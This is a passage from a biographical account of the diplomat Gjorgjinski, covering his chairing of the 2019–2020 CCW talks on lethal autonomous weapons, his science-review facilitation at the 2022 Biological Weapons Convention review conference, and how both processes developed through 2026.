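Gjorgjinski, listed in UN Geneva's record of the meeting as the former chargé d'affaires of North Macedonia, presented the group's report by video. Khalil-ur-Rahman Hashmi of Pakistan chaired the meeting, which ran from 13 to 15 November. Acheson (2019) reports in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* that the final negotiations took place behind closed doors, in small rooms without interpretation. On the last day, Russia spoke seventeen times on the final report, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019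 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*.

The members endorsed the eleven principles and attached them to their report. They also accepted the word "development" in the mandate, so the group would now make recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of the framework. Gjorgjinski had asked for this, though Brehm thought the mandate still left room for initiatives pointing in "radically different directions".

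He was less successful on the number of meeting days. Russia alone opposed more days, arguing that the treaty's finances were worrying and that 10 days a year were enough. The compromise was 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021, with the exact number left to the next annual meeting.

| | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gjorgjinski's fifths, applied to 30 days | 12 | 18, including 6 for negotiation | 30 |
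| Russia's position | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Agreed in November 2019 | 10 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 30 |

The group would get at least Russia's figure of 20 days and at most all 30, with more of the 30 in 2021 than he had suggested. With 20 days, his division into fifths would have produced eight days and twelve, with only four for negotiation. The members also made the meetings depend on available funds and chose Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia as chair for 2020.

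To address the money problem, the CCW's members set up a voluntary working capital fund and a limit on yearly spending, much like those the BWC's members had adopted under Gjorgjinski in December 2018. This time the proposals came from the chair of the CCW's annual meeting. The members, with Brazil and Venezuela present, also described full and timely payment as a "prerequisite" for the treaty's sustainability, a word those two countries had forced out of the BWC report.

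### Praise for the chair, and less for the result

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots usually thanked Gjorgjinski before criticising the talks. In March it praised his chairing of the meeting but said it was "dismayed" that a small group of states had limited the ambition of the majority. On 20 August it thanked him again but warned that his recommendations could mean two more years of talk without action, according to Wareham's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward*. She told the meeting that "constructive ambiguity may aid diplomacy" but would not calm the public's fears.

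By late October 2019, thirty states had called for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons, although China wanted to ban only their use. According to Wareham and Kantack (2020), in *Report on Activities*, about a dozen states opposed negotiating new law, including the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Several of these opponents were among the countries most likely to build the weapons.

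Governments that considered existing law sufficient did not see a report without a treaty mandate as a failure. IHL already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters or that cause disproportionate harm to civilians. Commanders may not use any weapon, autonomous or not, unless they can keep within those limits. Russia argued in its March paper that a person still decides whether and how to use an autonomous weapon when planning the operation. It also expected more accurate weapons to hit fewer civilians by mistake, in which case a ban might lead to more deaths.

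The argument depends heavily on states checking their own weapons properly. Austria pointed out that each state conducts weapons reviews at its own discretion, so the reviews do not create international standards. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, added that functions based on machine learning are difficult to review. Brazil also objected because it feared that autonomous weapons would weaken the idea that somebody must answer for an attack. Principle (b) includes that idea, but there was no agreement in 2019 on what a commander would have to know or do for the responsibility to be more than a formality.

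The Campaign repeatedly warned that states wanting a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others had done for landmines and cluster bombs. That would require a government willing to lead and pay for the process, and at the end of 2019 Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin could not tell which one might.

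## From 2020: a second term, the biological weapons review and science diplomacy

TWAS describes Gjorgjinski as chair of the 2019 and 2020 expert groups on LAWS. This common description omits Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, whom the CCW's members had chosen as chair for 2020 and who did most of that year's preparation. Gjorgjinski replaced him at the end of August 2020 and chaired one five-day session, which produced no decisions. The report that TWAS ranks "among the most advanced" international texts on artificial intelligence must therefore be the 2019 report.

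### The change of chair

The group had planned to meet on 22–26 June and 10–14 August 2020. When the pandemic prevented the June session, Kārkliņš asked governments for written comments on the eleven Guiding Principles and how they applied them at home. Twenty-six member states contributed, along with the Non-Aligned Movement and several campaign groups, according to Laura Bruun in SIPRI's yearbook.

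Kārkliņš found six recurring points in the replies. Governments agreed, for instance, that IHL governs the use of these weapons and that the CCW is still the right place to discuss them. On human control, they agreed only that they still had to work out how much the law requires, which principle (c) had left open in 2019.

The new chair introduced himself in a letter of 27 August, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Kārkliņš's paper on the six points is dated 15 September, when he no longer chaired the group. Bruun gives no reason for the change. Kārkliņš may have moved to a new post, as ambassadors in Geneva often do in the summer, but that is a guess.

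A quarrel seems unlikely. The United States, in its opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), thanked Gjorgjinski for "stepping in" and Kārkliņš for his work. Kārkliņš returned on the third day to present his paper as former chair. Gjorgjinski was a convenient replacement because he knew the subject and came from the same regional group as Kārkliņš.

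### Five days in September

The members disagreed about whether to meet online. France and the United States wanted to continue by whatever means were available. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected that some delegations lacked the technology or would have to take part at awkward hours. France had made a similar complaint about Gjorgjinski's informal days in 2019. Russia wanted to postpone the meetings until all delegations could attend in person. The group settled on one week in September and another in November, with some delegates in the room and others online.

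The session ran from 21 to 25 September. Russia stayed away. Fifty-six states took part, including Egypt, which had signed the treaty but was not a party to it. Earlier meetings on the subject had drawn about 90 on average, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene*. The Campaign suspected that many governments had run out of time because registration opened only days before.

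Gjorgjinski had less than four weeks to prepare. In 2019 he had dispensed with general statements, but this time about three dozen speakers filled much of the first day with them. In the substantive debate, positions had changed little. Switzerland and the non-aligned countries worried that autonomy makes a weapon's effects harder to predict, and a commander who cannot foresee them cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate. Australia, Finland, Sweden and the United States proposed dealing with unpredictability through risk assessments, training and legal advisers.

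An unusual alliance formed over the word "lethal". Germany and Ireland did not want lethality to define the category, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it. Austria, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States agreed. In practice, a definition based on lethality might leave out a system that its makers intended only for destroying vehicles or radars.

The phrase "human control" was now in wide use, although US insistence had helped remove it from the 2019 conclusions. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted at least 30 states that used it, out of 46 that spoke, and at least 16 of those 30 referred to "meaningful" human control. Britain and the United States preferred "human–machine teaming". That phrase did not settle the old dispute about whether someone must be able to intervene after launching a weapon.

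On the Wednesday, Gjorgjinski proposed holding informal consultations and appointing "friends of the chair", diplomats who help a chair consult on particular subjects. Cuba, Venezuela, Costa Rica, France, Austria and Pakistan responded, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. He also suggested legal, technological and military work streams, covering the same subjects he had set aside for 2020 in his summary the year before. He was in effect trying to carry out that timetable nine months late, with half the meeting days.

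The work streams did not start in 2020. The second session was due on 2–6 November, and a draft programme was ready on 27 October, but the members postponed the session until delegates could attend in person. Bruun writes that arguments about formalities largely replaced the debate on weapons that year, and that some states, Russia in particular, may have deliberately exploited this. But the health restrictions were genuine, so it is hard to tell obstruction from caution.

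### The summary of April 2021

Gjorgjinski's account of the September session was published almost seven months later, on 19 April 2021. Six days earlier, Russia had submitted a paper on the standing of the 2020 meetings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Russia objected to the partly online format and insisted that the September meeting had "no official status". If Russia was right, the expert group had not formally met in 2020 and its chair had only an informal exchange of views to summarise.

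According to Human Rights Watch, the dispute that held up the summary also contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November 2020. In April 2021, members finally agreed in writing on that year's meeting dates, programme and office holders. Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium became chair of the expert group for 2021 and wrote to delegations on 26 April, a week after his predecessor's summary came out.

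Russia could not veto the summary, but no government had to accept it. Gjorgjinski based it on his own observations of the debate and on 30 written submissions from states and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Russia's diplomats had stayed away, but Russia had also sent a written commentary, so its views were available to him.

According to the summary, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, many delegations believed that armed forces cannot comply with international humanitarian law without "human control, involvement or judgement". Gjorgjinski listed the rival terms together, so a government could read the sentence as support for whichever one it preferred. He was firmer that humans must make the judgements needed to authorise armed force.

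He also described the practical means of control that delegations had discussed. Commanders could limit how long a weapon operates, how far it travels and which of its functions work autonomously. Operators should understand the system well enough to be confident that it will work as intended in a particular attack, and should be able to override it or switch it off. He stressed that people should exercise control close to the time of the attack. For example, a drone that must find its target within ten minutes and two kilometres of a known position is more predictable than one that can search a province for a day.

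His boldest claim was that there was an "emerging consensus" that nobody can use fully autonomous weapons beyond human control in accordance with IHL. This was generous, because one of the main opponents of new rules had not attended the meeting. The claim also depends on what "beyond human control" means, since a government that considers a commander's decision to launch sufficient control could agree with it and conclude that it owns no such weapons. Gjorgjinski did not take a position on a ban, but Human Rights Watch, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, repeatedly cited his summary as evidence that most member states were moving towards a treaty.

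### From "development" to "elaborate"

Under Pecsteen, the group worked through four versions of a draft report between 22 November and 8 December 2021. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes how the group could not agree on any of them, so the CCW's Review Conference that month received no agreed report. The mandate to work on the "development" of a framework, for which Gjorgjinski had argued in 2019, expired without the recommendations it was meant to produce.

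The talks continued, and in 2023 members asked the experts to formulate elements of an "instrument" without prejudging its nature, which again postponed the choice between a treaty and something weaker. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, seven countries proposed starting them: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

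On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The states did not commit to making it binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International.

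"Elaborate" more clearly suggests drafting than "develop" did in 2019, and members now have until 2028 to produce a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, as most campaigners did. The consensus rule will still apply to any text.

### Science advice for the Biological Weapons Convention

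Gjorgjinski had meanwhile returned to the BWC. Its Ninth Review Conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, a year late because of the pandemic. The president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, appointed him facilitator for science and technology, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports, *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (CBW Events, 2022).

He was also a vice-chair of the Drafting Committee, which never formally met. Iran questioned whether the committee should handle matters of substance, and Russia pointed out that the conference had not referred any text to it. As a compromise, the committee's chair presided over a closed "informal plenary" that did much of the committee's work.

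On the third day Bencini invited the chairs of recent annual meetings to discuss their experience. Gjorgjinski said the 2018–2020 programme had achieved a good deal of substance but "very little on making effective use" of it. He cited the 2018 work on finances as an example of how an annual meeting can steer the treaty. He also criticised the links between the technical and political meetings, with good reason given what had happened to the experts' work in December 2018.

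The treaty had a similar problem with scientific advice. Gene editing and related tools can improve medicine and farming, but they can also help someone make a weapon, and the field changes a lot in the five years between Review Conferences. Many governments had long wanted a permanent body to follow new developments and advise members. Gjorgjinski's job was to find a design that all of them could accept. He worked with delegates for months on the body's terms of reference and rules of procedure, according to Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*.

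The design under discussion combined a scientific advisory group open to every member with a reporting committee of limited size. An open group is hard to accuse of excluding anyone, but a hundred or more experts cannot easily write a report together. A small committee can, though governments without a seat may distrust it. The harder questions were who would sit on the committee and how far it could depart from the views of the larger group.

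The facilitators put their proposals into a joint paper, which became the draft of the final document's section on future work. Almost every delegation that raised the subject supported some form of regular science review, but the proposal lost detail with each draft in the final week.

| Text | Name of the scientific body | New staff posts in the treaty's support unit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December | Scientific Advisory Process | 4 |
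| 13 December | Scientific Advisory Board | 2 |
| 15 December | Scientific Advisory Group, with a Scientific Reporting Committee | 2 |
| Final document, 16 December | A "mechanism", with no description of its structure | 1 |

The drafters removed details to make the text easier to accept, but some of the cuts were counterproductive because delegates then asked how the two parts would work together. Some delegates also thought the package favoured science review over help with peaceful research, which developing countries had wanted for decades.

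### Iran's objection and the final text

Iran had long opposed a scientific advisory body. At the start of the conference it said that any science review "should have tangible results for developing states". On 14 December, two days before the conference ended, it rejected most of the proposals for future work, including the advisory body.

When asked why, the Iranian delegation cited "unilateral coercive measures", its term for sanctions. The treaty's Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Iran, Cuba and others argued that sanctions break this promise by denying them vaccines and laboratory supplies. In their view, wealthier states wanted closer attention to biology's dangers while withholding its benefits. Guthrie answered that the rejected package contained far more practical cooperation than earlier ones, and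 that its loss would hurt developing countries most.

Iran's position had changed since the 2016 Review Conference, when it also removed most of the plans for future work, arguing that a busy programme of meetings would make governments content to go without a binding verification agreement. That argument was much weaker in 2022, because verification was back on the agenda and the US supported discussing it.

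On the evening of 15 December the negotiators discussed the scientific and cooperation bodies together. The scientific section shrank that night, while the cooperation section stayed mostly intact. By the next day both sections had lost the details of how the bodies would operate. The conference adopted its final document at 18.14 on 16 December. Members decided to develop one mechanism for science review and another for cooperation, but left the recommendations for establishing them to a new Working Group on strengthening the treaty.

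Iran caused some of the losses, but it was Russia that rejected the draft review of how members had carried out the treaty's articles, after a dispute that included Russian allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. Mackby and Katakam report that there was still resounding applause at the end, because many delegates had feared they would not agree on any document.

### The mechanism in late 2026

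The BWC Working Group had up to 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026, and the Review Conference had encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025. Its chair submitted the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for the December 2025 session, but the members did not agree on it in time.

In February 2026 they were still discussing whether the science mechanism should report by consensus, according to CBW Events. Many of those who wanted consensus were willing to accept a report that recorded differing views among experts. After the 2018 meeting, Lentzos had suggested something similar for the treaty's political reports.

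The two-part design remained in place through these years of negotiation. In August 2026 the group agreed on one paragraph about the topics for an open Review Group and three about the composition of a Reporting Committee, including how to replace a member who leaves early. The support unit counted 93.5% of the whole draft report as settled or nearly so, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

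As of early December 2026, however, the mechanism still does not exist. The Working Group's last session is due on 7–11 December, and the next Review Conference is due in 2027. The remaining disputes, including over sanctions, could still block the agreed paragraphs on science, because governments treat the report as a package. Bencini warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

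Pakistan now facilitates the science and technology talks. Guthrie's account of the August session does not mention Gjorgjinski, and any influence he still has on the mechanism probably comes from his work in 2022.

### Back at DiploFoundation

By June 2023 Gjorgjinski was a senior fellow at DiploFoundation, where he had tutored in the 2000s. He worked on the security and diplomatic aspects of new science and technology. That month he spoke in Trieste at a course on science diplomacy, a loose term for using research in foreign policy and diplomacy to help research. TWAS ran the course with the American Association for the Advancement of Science for 13 pairs of scientists and policymakers from around the world.

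In a video interview that TWAS published on 9 August 2023, he called science and diplomacy "the perfect coupling" and argued that the world needs the two together to deal with the enormous scientific breakthroughs under way. This fits his complaint to the Review Conference eight months earlier that the treaty's technical and political meetings were poorly connected.

The interview is also the latest dated record of his position. He was still part of North Macedonia's delegation in December 2022, and it is unclear whether he had left the foreign service by the following summer or held the fellowship while still serving.
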